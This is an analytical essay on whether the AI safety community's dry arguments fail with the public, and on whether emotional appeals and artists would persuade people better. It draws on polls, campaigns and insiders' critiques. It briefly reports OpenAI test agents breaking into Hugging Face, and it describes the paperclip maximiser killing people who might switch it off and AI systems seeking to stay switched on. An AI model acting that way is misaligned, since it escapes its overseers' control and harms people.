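# Persuading the public of AI risk: analytical argument, emotional appeals and the role of artists

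## The claim, and the community it is about

Warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm come mostly from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and advocates trying to prevent that harm. Some people who share the worry think the community argues in the wrong way for the audience it now needs. They say most people don't respond to its dry, analytical style, and that emotional messages from actors, musicians and other cultural figures would reach more of them. This view is plausible, but it combines several claims about psychology, fame and politics, and some could be true even if others are false.

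### The AI safety community and its fears

Scholars disagree about what "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) first consider the simplest definition, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this definition conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a more specific group, which developed from the early 2000s around effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that uses quantitative reasoning to look for the donations and careers that do the most good. Longtermism is the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions today. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss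 of humanity's prospects. Many members of the group also belong to the rationalist movement, whose followers try to reason more accurately and meet on the web forum LessWrong. Observers often contrast this group with the "AI ethics" community, whose researchers and activists prioritise the documented, present-day harms of AI.

The community is small and close. Its members cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of them work, live and go out with one another, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. The best known, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups concerned with advanced AI. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI.)

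Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, and they cannot read its goals off the numbers afterwards. The fear is that if a system outperformed people at nearly everything and had goals at odds with theirs, it would compete with them for resources and win. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and the field grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Yudkowsky added that people could not learn from their errors as they do in other sciences, because a failed first attempt would kill them. Others in the community are less sure. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who put the chance of doom below 20 percent,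 called his remedy "absolutely insane".

### From specialists to the public

MIRI turned its attention to the public late. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounted the history in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The founders set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute switched to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it built communities interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. It then moved to theoretical research and, in 2017, to an engineering programme that its leaders later judged to have largely failed. Bourgon wrote that MIRI's outreach during these years was mostly to "the sort of people who might do relevant technical work".

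Other parts of the community courted executives, donors and officials. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from the spring of 2026, describes this as a deliberate choice. Members believed that a few clever, well-connected people could do more than a crowd, and they worried that public attention would set off a race to build the systems they feared. They had some reason to worry, since a bestseller on the danger, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

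The silence was never complete, though. Hilden recounts in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has campaigned publicly on AI, nuclear weapons and climate change for about a decade, and that its team found it hard to keep the Terminator out of the coverage. Even this community recruited partly through fiction, since many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction with helping to draw them into the field.

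MIRI changed course in 2023. Bourgon gave two main reasons: the institute had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and non-specialists had taken the warning more seriously than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) then named broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority. The landmarks on the way from specialists to the public are few:

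- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, in which he argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would be difficult to control and could take over the world.
- 29 March 2023: TIME publishes Yudkowsky's article. He calls for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI systems, which governments should enforce by airstrike if they must. For a week it draws more traffic than any other page on the magazine's site.
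- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, publishes one sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio sign it. So do the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the technology.
- 16 September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It becomes a bestseller.
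- 2026: Campaigns spread beyond the community. In March unions and religious groups endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), among them SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union. In October activists in 50 US cities and college campuses join a walkout to demand a freeze on AI development, as reported in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

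### Four links in the claim

The argument for emotional messages and famous messengers runs through four links:

1. The community's analytical habits of argument make its message fail with the public.
2. Emotional messages work better.
3. Artists and celebrities can deliver those messages to people whom researchers do not reach.
4. The attention gained leads to action that lowers the risk.

A reader of Transformer made the complaint about analytical argument in a comment on the site, writing that the community's appeals rest on abstract calculations about billions of future lives and contain few human stories, whereas climate scientists did at least make their research understandable. Testing this requires showing that the community does argue this way, and that the style is at fault rather than the strangeness of the subject or the reputation of the speaker. It also requires defining failure.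 Failure cannot mean that nobody believes the warning, because the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) already cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Some of the community's writing is also emotional. Yudkowsky's TIME article ends with the deaths of children, and one forum member reported breaking down in tears over it.

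The case for emotional messages doesn't specify what they should do better than analytical ones. A film could frighten viewers but leave them feeling that nothing can be done. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a group called the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task is less to convince people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". If he is right, an experiment that measures only fear won't show whether a message works.

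In ArtsHub's *Artists can help us fight AI's existential threats*, the writer Nanci Nott calls creative people uniquely qualified to explore the issues, and suggests songs about humanity's precarious position and plays that put bodiless characters in ethical predicaments. Nott offers no evidence that such works change what an audience thinks. As the article also shows, artists have their own quarrel with AI companies, over lost commissions and the use of their work without permission. That gives them a reason to speak out and a true story to tell, but their audience may come away thinking about copyright rather than existential risk.

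The step from public attention to lower risk is the longest, and the one where the most can go wrong. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI names officials as its main audience but argues that elected officials want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. Sceptics doubt that the public would call for the right thing. The commentator Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would take up whatever attracts supporters, such as opposition to data centres, and drop existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised constituencies will shape what it passes. Attention can also do harm. The book *Superintelligence* helped bring about OpenAI, and in April 2026 police arrested a twenty-year-old over a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's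 chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had written online about existential risk.

### Concern, salience and mobilisation

People who argue about whether the public "cares" about AI risk often mean different things by the word. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk. Salience is how high they rank it among the problems they care about. Mobilisation is what they do about it, such as signing petitions, donating, protesting or voting.

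A parent whose child crosses a busy road on the way to school might say that the crossing terrifies her, which shows high concern. If asked what matters most in the coming council election, she might name rent and the hospital but not the crossing, so its salience is low. If she has not written to the council or gone to a meeting, there is no mobilisation. Her neighbour, who has no children and no strong feelings about the road, might still mobilise by signing a petition because a friend is collecting signatures.

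People who have thought about AI for years also differ in the same ways. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and found that many AI safety advocates were much less open to drastic measures, despite their sense of urgency.

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. The October walkout had at least two. It was organised by Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions had founded that summer. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quoted, near the top, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. This is an extinction frame, which leads with the claim that AI could kill everyone. Protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco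 office held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". This is a concrete-harm frame, which leads with a present or near harm.

The messenger is the person or organization the audience sees delivering a message, as distinct from its content. The messengers were most of the point of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). One of its stated purposes was to make widely known how many experts and public figures took the danger seriously, and 22 words from an unknown author would hardly have done that. The effects of messenger and content are easy to confuse in practice. If a singer's tearful video is more persuasive than a professor's lecture, the difference may be due to the singer, the tears or the video's shorter length.

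### What different kinds of evidence can show

When the TIME article appeared, members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether it would alienate outsiders. One member sent it to four friends with no connection to the movement or to AI. The first thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically, while the second favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought. The member noted that four friends are not a representative sample.

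Researchers and campaigners have produced better evidence than this, of four main kinds. A survey shows what people answer at one moment and, if it is repeated in the same words, how the answers change. It does not show why they changed, and respondents do not have to act on what they say. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see a message, a different one or none. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the groups are large, a clear difference in their later answers comes from the message. But the setting is somewhat artificial, since participants are often paid to watch, and a change of mind measured minutes later may be gone in a week. In a before-and-after study, researchers question people before and after a real event such as the release of a film. The audience is a natural one, but other things happened in the same weeks, and people who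 buy a ticket to a disaster film differ from people who stay at home. A campaign report is an organiser's own account of signatures, views, donations or events. It is often the only record of what people did, so it is useful for studying mobilisation. But organisers choose what to count, and they seldom have a comparable group that the campaign did not reach.

Irreplaceable's page for the October 2026 walkout says that in June 1982 a million people filled Central Park to demand a nuclear freeze, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This wording suggests that the march caused the retreat, but the fact that it came first doesn't establish that it changed either government's mind. Reports of size need the same care. The walkout took place across 50 cities and campuses, but KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office.

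## Surveys of experts and the public

AI researchers as a group think human extinction from AI is unlikely, though far from impossible, and most Americans say in polls that the possibility worries them. These findings contradict the picture of alarmed experts and an untroubled public, which is often held by people who say the AI safety community fails to persuade the public. The two groups do differ on how likely a catastrophe is, whether to fear the machines or the people using them, and how much the issue matters compared with everyday concerns such as rent.

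### What AI researchers expect

Much of the evidence on researchers' views comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 among 2,778 people who work on AI. One question asked how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents could give any number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that adapted the question for its own audience, reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave much higher numbers.

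*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers in the same survey, depending on how Grace's team worded the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A campaigner can therefore truthfully say that about two in five researchers put the danger at one in ten or higher, while a sceptic can cite the typical researcher's estimate of one in twenty. Even one in twenty is very high by ordinary standards, since no regulator would certify an airliner with that chance of crashing. But the answers date from 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that researchers may well answer differently now.

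The people who warn the public tend to come from the alarmed minority. Klainerman (2026) collected some of their estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Irving gave no time horizon and Williams assumed that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Still, both are at least ten times the median in Grace's survey.

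Audiences can be as unrepresentative as speakers. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience gave a median answer of about 50 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference between this answer and the researchers' largely to self-selection, though the organisers had also changed the question slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Someone who speaks mostly at events like this could easily mistake 50 percent for the expert view.

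### Experts and the public side by side

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed AI experts and US adults in 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025. Of about 1,000 experts, 47 percent were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15 percent were more concerned than excited. Among US adults, 11 percent were more excited and 51 percent were more concerned. Experts as a group are therefore less worried about AI than the public is, and the researchers who are alarmed about it are not typical of experts.

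Pew's question was about daily life. The groups are harder to compare on extinction because pollsters seldom ask the public for a probability. The closest available evidence is a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults, which the London firm Public First ran online in mid-September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent of respondents said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and another 26 percent called it moderate. "Moderate" has no fixed percentage, and a researcher whose estimate is 5 percent might choose that word. "Almost certain" is less ambiguous, and the roughly one in six Americans who chose it are far more pessimistic than the typical researcher was in 2023.

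The public is no less worried than experts that AI could end humanity. But the AI risk community puts the odds higher than most researchers did when Grace's team surveyed them, so a listener who doubts a 50 percent chance of doom may agree with the average specialist. A more moving message wouldn't settle that disagreement.

### Public opinion up to 2025

Americans were uneasy about AI before most of them had used a chatbot. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in June 2025, as New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025) recounts. By June 2026 it was 52 percent, with only 9 percent more excited. Most of the souring therefore took place before 2026. (In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short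 definition and spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the first point in the series isn't strictly comparable.)

Worry about the worst outcomes was also common by 2023, the year of the 61 percent poll that the Center for AI Safety cited. Accounts of the next two years differ. One online post from 2026 credits the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, with finding that worry about losing control of the technology fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), whose lead authors work at Seismic, says concern about loss of control was "holding steady", with around 60 percent of people concerned in various polls, including Seismic's own. The paper's account is the one to rely on, because it argues that warnings of extinction have failed to move the public, and a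 collapse in concern would have been its best evidence. The finding is still rough, since it rests on polls by different organisations, including a British government department.

Trippenbach and colleagues also point to research in which both experts and the public considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. This is consistent with widespread concern, because people can worry about events they think are unlikely, as homeowners do when they insure against fire.

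Many people were concerned about AI, but far fewer saw it as a priority. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change as a problem. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. The survey is the strongest evidence for the view that the warnings had not got through, since it took place two years after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

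The ranking may, however, understate how much AI matters to people. In the press release for its survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic Foundation reported that people expected AI to make their lives worse in personal ways, by eroding relationships or making it harder for their children to find work. A parent worried about their children's job prospects might well name unemployment as the bigger problem, and a pollster would then record a worry about unemployment, not AI. Seismic also said that concern was on the edge of breaking into the mainstream, but its optimism deserves some caution because the organisation exists to bring that about.

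A year later, AI ranked higher in a different survey. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. Public First included countries such as Brazil, India and Nigeria, and it asked about the coming five years, which gave people who see AI as a future problem more reason to name it. The difference from Seismic's result therefore shouldn't be read as a sharp rise in concern. The surveys suggest that how highly people rank AI depends a good deal on whether the question is about the present or the future.

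### How the wording changes the answer

Polls of the same population can produce widely different results, so the first thing to check is who answered. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys whose pollsters picked respondents at random, mostly from telephone numbers or postal addresses. He excluded opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and gave an example of how they can mislead. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 percent.

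The available answers also affect the results. Pew offers a middle option, "equally concerned and excited", which 37 percent of respondents chose in June 2026. Quinnipiac University offered no middle option when it asked Americans in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent said more good and 55 percent more harm. Optimists therefore make up about a tenth of the country on Pew's question and a third on Quinnipiac's. Roser nevertheless found more people negative than positive in all five surveys, and that agreement across different wordings is better evidence of public opinion than any single percentage.

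Surveys outside his selection agree less. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found slightly more Americans excited about AI (36 percent) than concerned (33 percent), while Pew found that year that half of Americans were more concerned than excited. People can therefore quote a 2025 poll to show either that Americans like AI or that they fear it. Both organisations offered an "equally" option, so the difference probably comes from who took part or what they read before the question.

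Response scales can also skew a result. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reported that 85 percent of 1,509 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were concerned about losing human oversight in the use of AI. The scale offered three levels of concern (extremely, very and somewhat) but only one option for a lack of concern, "not at all concerned", which left mild doubters with no moderate choice except "somewhat". Counting only people who were extremely or very concerned lowers the figure to 58 percent.

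The words used to describe AI also affect public confidence in it. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that 51 percent of people worldwide had confidence in "narrow" AI, meaning systems for a single task such as translation or spam filtering, but that confidence dropped when they heard the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". The AI safety community uses these terms routinely, and they seem to frighten people.

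### The polls of autumn 2026

In the second half of September 2026, several American pollsters asked about catastrophic risk within a few days of one another. The most widely quoted result comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the Americans surveyed, 73 percent were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent), while 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

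The scale is balanced, but the question is easy to say yes to. Respondents could agree that a threat "could potentially" arise from "future" systems without thinking it probable, and they didn't have to weigh it against the price of food. The answers show that most Americans see some danger to human survival and dislike it, but not how large they think the danger is or what they would give up to reduce it.

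CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want companies to slow the development of AI without stopping it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 percent found it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

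Support for a slowdown is broad, but the form it takes depends on the options pollsters offer. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for AI companies, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In Politico's poll, which offered a starker choice, 48 percent agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac found much wider agreement on another policy, with 86 percent saying that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows them down.

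People who agree that AI is a threat differ over what they fear. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, which is the central fear of the AI safety community. Someone who fears that terrorists or a hostile government will use powerful AI can sincerely tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival, and may still see little point in alignment research. Some measures, such as a pause, would address both fears, but others wouldn't. A campaigner who counts the whole 73 percent as supporters of alignment research is including people who worry mainly about human misuse of AI.

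In *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, poll respondent Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his main concern. He imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. But he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Theusch is afraid but lacks what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that he can take some action that would reduce the threat. One interview can't show how common this combination is, but a high figure for concern may include many people who have resigned themselves.

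### What preceded the rise

Headlines that autumn described concern about AI as surging, and it had risen sharply on some questions. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that the share who worried AI was moving too fast had grown. The share expecting AI to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years had risen sharply, mostly because young adults had changed their minds.

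Other measures barely moved. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September, although some of the year's most alarming AI news came between the two. The share Pew found to be more concerned than excited about AI rose only two points between June 2025 and June 2026. The best reading is that the public already had a dim view of AI in general and became more worried about particular things, including its speed and its effect on the environment.

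There are many possible causes. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and Quinnipiac opened its September release by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The Express Tribune noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI. Campaigning over the previous year had included a bestselling book on extinction, a declaration that unions and churches endorsed and many videos by online creators. Data centres had also become a separate political issue.

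Polls can't separate the effects of these causes. The events came close together, and one often led to another. An executive can cite a break-in as a warning, a campaigner can share a clip of that warning, and the same person can see all of it in the same week. No comparable group of Americans missed the news, so there is no control group. The surveys are also far apart. If a pollster asks a question in 2023 and again in 2026, any change in the answers could have happened at any time in between. A better design would ask the same people the same question every week and record what they had seen, but people who seek out AI news would still differ from people who avoid it.

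The break-in at Hugging Face came too late to explain what Pew found in June, and the walkout of October 2026 came too late to explain the September polls. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through an open letter calling for a pause, the 2023 statement and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until they spiked in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides after conversations with chatbots. This suggests that a concrete event can draw attention when a series of expert warnings has not. But it is a single spike, and people who worry about extinction don't necessarily search for the term.

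Public distrust of AI executives may weaken their warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent considered such statements marketing. People seem able to distrust the companies and still believe a warning that goes against the companies' interests. Independent experts are trusted somewhat more. When Fathom asked in 2025 whom people trusted to ensure that AI develops with proper guardrails, 55 percent named independent specialists, 50 percent tech companies and 42 percent federal agencies, according to Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025).

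### A partisan split opens

In the United States, liberals and conservatives used to be about equally likely to fear that AI would end humanity, but liberals are now more likely to. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, so the exact levels are less reliable than the direction of change. But a rise of 19 points among liberals, compared with a fall of one point among conservatives, is hard to attribute to the panel.

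Conservatives didn't become less worried, so there was no backlash against the warnings. Their level of concern stayed the same through three years of news that made liberals much more worried. One possible explanation for the difference is that people follow politicians they trust. President Trump has dismissed talk of existential risk and presents AI as a race with China, which gives liberals who distrust him a reason to take the opposite view. It's also possible that the summer's incidents raised conservatives' concern while Trump's message lowered it again. YouGov's figures are consistent with either explanation.

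The size of the partisan split varies with the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports one of the widest gaps on how serious the risks of AI are, from a poll for The Economist conducted from 18 to 21 September. Independents fell between the two parties, with 45 percent calling the risks very serious.

| Survey answer, 2026 | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap in points | Source |
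|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | Democrats 56% | Republicans 49% | 7 | Roser |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September) | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 | The Express Tribune |
| Developers should pause (Politico, September) | Harris voters 58% | Trump voters 44% | 14 | The Express Tribune |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 | YouGov |
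| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | Democrats 76% | Republicans 54% | 22 | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious (Economist/YouGov, September) | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 | YouGov |

Six in ten Trump voters see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and more than half of Republicans think it is moving too fast. The parties agree more on whether AI is dangerous than on how grave the danger is or what to do about it. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, but Democrats care more about the environmental impact and Republicans more about competing with China. A campaign about control or jobs therefore has a ready audience in both parties, while one about the water that data centres use has one mainly among Democrats.

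### The November 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were a chance for public concern about AI to mobilise voters. Fortune reported in October that data centres had become prominent in some major races. But to choose a party based on AI, voters had to believe that it would handle AI better than the other, and fewer than half of adults did. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

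AI was a newly prominent issue in the 2026 midterms, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Candidates of both parties campaigned on concrete harms: job losses, utility bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

According to Transformer's analysis of the election results, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Groups that campaigned for AI safety did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly, but one party won by wide margins that year, so a group's record depends heavily on which candidates it backed. The local contests where AI did appear to sway voters gave them something nearby to vote for or against, and no ballot offered a comparable choice about human extinction.

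## What insiders say about how the community argues

The complaint that the AI safety community puts ordinary people off comes mostly from its own members and allies. They disagree about which habits are responsible, and some defend the community's dry style on principle. A British campaign group has taken the argument that AI could cause human extinction directly to politicians and won more support than the people it consulted thought possible.

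### The habits that critics blame

The community's arguments tend to be long. One supporter counted nine emails about AI safety in one week, averaging 2,699 words. Most of the emails linked to much longer articles. The supporter admired the writing and didn't want it changed, but thought the community also needed something for people with only a few minutes to spare.

Much of the early writing relied on thought experiments. According to Transformer, Bostrom popularised the best-known one, the paperclip maximiser, in a 2003 philosophy paper. The reader imagines a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might try to switch it off and their bodies contain useful atoms. The story illustrates that a machine can be deadly without being malicious, but it puts some readers off. One newcomer to effective altruism who was looking for material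 on AI risk came across the paperclip maximiser first and dismissed the whole subject as stupid.

Academics were wary too. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed researchers focused on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, compared this wariness to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

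The community also has its own vocabulary. Members say "x-risk" for existential risk and "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Even specialists don't know some of the terms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The experts who knew the fewest of these concepts were the least concerned. Jargon may be keeping them from understanding the danger, or people who are already worried may read more about it. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many held that view without having heard of instrumental convergence.

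Even protest signs carry caveats. Celia Ford, reporting for Transformer on a march in San Francisco in March 2026, noted a sign that read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID". The last two words allude to the OpenAI board's reason for dismissing Sam Altman in 2023, which few passers-by would recognise. Ford also described the demand that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does. The condition is sensible, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, but it makes the demand hard to chant.

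Ford connects the community's preference for private influence with distrust from several sides. A former official in the Biden administration said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as just to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil". Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, said the usual reaction elsewhere is "Who are you guys?" Singh also told Transformer that people in the field rarely do anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. Public outreach can't meet that standard in advance, because people can only get the proof by trying it.

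### Seventeen experts on the field's mistakes

In 2024 an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts whether their community had made any big mistakes. Nine thought it relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Six said it could communicate better with the wider world, and three said it had underestimated what public support and government policy could achieve. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of the interviews published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that there was no consensus and that the focus varied a good deal from person to person.

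The critics of the community's communication disagreed on a remedy. Four respondents thought some of its voices were too extreme or strange. But Krueger, also one of the 17, said the community was too afraid of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which attract attention and express the concern clearly. Another respondent, Ben Cottier, wanted higher standards of debate and more empathy for opponents because he feared polarisation would lead to less action.

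Six out of 17 is a minimum, since the interviewer counted only people who brought the subject up. But the sample was small and not representative, and the interviewees had no reason to praise what went well because they were asked about mistakes.

The most common complaint, made by nine interviewees, was that the community relies too much on theory. They thought its arguments were long, abstract and short of evidence, and they wanted more contact with real AI systems. A researcher could follow that advice and still write as drily as before. The interviews therefore support the charge that the community argues too abstractly, but they do not support appealing to emotion instead.

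Some of the complaints had little to do with style. Concern about safety played a part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Daniel Filan compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies, and said an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong. Richard Ngo, who used to work at two of the AI companies, said that outsiders can't easily tell the community's stated motives from a plain pursuit of power. A moving film wouldn't remove that suspicion, and might deepen it if viewers found out who had paid for the film.

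### The case for dry argument

The fullest defence of how the community argues is "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", a 2017 essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read. Alexander divides the ways of winning a dispute into two kinds. Symmetric weapons, such as violence and, in his view, rhetoric, work equally well for everyone, while asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, work better for the side that is right. People who rely on symmetric weapons will win if they are richer or more talented than their opponents, whether or not they are correct. Alexander grants that reasoned argument is slow and has to proceed almost one person at a time, but he values it because it can also correct the people who use it.

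Actors and songwriters can work for either side of the AI risk debate, and the AI industry has more money to hire them than the community does. Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. If the debate comes down to production budgets, the community will probably lose.

One reply is that emotion isn't manipulation when it fits the facts. A driver who feels nothing on learning that the brakes have failed hasn't understood the news. On this view, an emotional message is fair if the audience would still feel the same knowing everything the speaker knows. The reply is sound, but it is difficult to apply to AI because experts' estimates of the risk differ so widely. A film that terrifies its viewers may match the views of the most alarmed researchers but exaggerate the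 danger as the typical researcher sees it. Careful prose can also mislead, since companies can pay for long reports with footnotes as easily as for advertisements.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection to mass outreach. He feared that it would slow AI down only by spreading false beliefs that happened to make the technology look risky, and he guessed that it would do more harm than good. Because he was worried about people believing false things, his objection might not apply to a short message that was accurate.

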